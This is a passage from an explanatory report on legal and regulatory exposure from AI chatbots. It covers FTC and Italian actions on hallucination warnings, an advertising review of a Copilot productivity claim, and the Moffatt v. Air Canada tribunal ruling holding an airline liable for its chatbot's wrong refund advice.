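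The FTC's October demands for documents are not findings that a company broke the law. On the day the FTC sent them, several state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

### Warnings and advertising standards

Italy's competition authority has treated a missing warning as a possible offence in itself. In June 2025, it opened an investigation into DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, for allegedly failing to tell users clearly and immediately that its models could hallucinate. It closed the case in January 2026 without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law, after the company made binding commitments to give clearer and more prominent warnings.

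Under its proposal, the FTC would not object to hallucinations alone, while the Italian authority's concern in its case was that users might not know about them. Neither approach would give a buyer an error rate.

The US advertising industry also reviews advertisements itself, through the National Advertising Division, which recommends changes. The division can't fine companies, but it can refer those that ignore its recommendations to the FTC. In 2025 it examined Microsoft's claim that between 67 and 75 per cent of Copilot users said they were more productive. It concluded that the study behind the claim measured how productive people felt rather than how much they produced, and recommended that Microsoft drop or change the claim, which Microsoft agreed to do.

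### When the deployer pays

These regulators' cases were all about what companies said, or failed to say, about their products. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer sued a deployer over what its chatbot told him. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He did so, but the airline refused the reduction because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

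Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. It also said the chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments in February 2024 because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and a customer had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

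The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada gave false information without taking reasonable care, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A deployer with records of properly testing its chatbot on its own customers' questions could better argue that it took reasonable care, though it might still lose.

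The decision does not bind other courts, even in Canada. The conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably not an LLM. But the reasoning did not depend on the technology and would apply equally to a chatbot that uses one.

The kitchen shop's legal risk would depend on when the customer asked. In the original example she had bought and opened the coffee machine before asking, so a wrong answer might cost her only the return postage. If the assistant had told her before she bought it that she could return an opened machine within thirty days, she could argue that she bought it because of that answer. A tribunal that followed *Moffatt* might order the shop to refund her. If the vendor's contract excluded liability for wrong answers, as the LexisNexis terms do, the shop would probably bear the cost itself.
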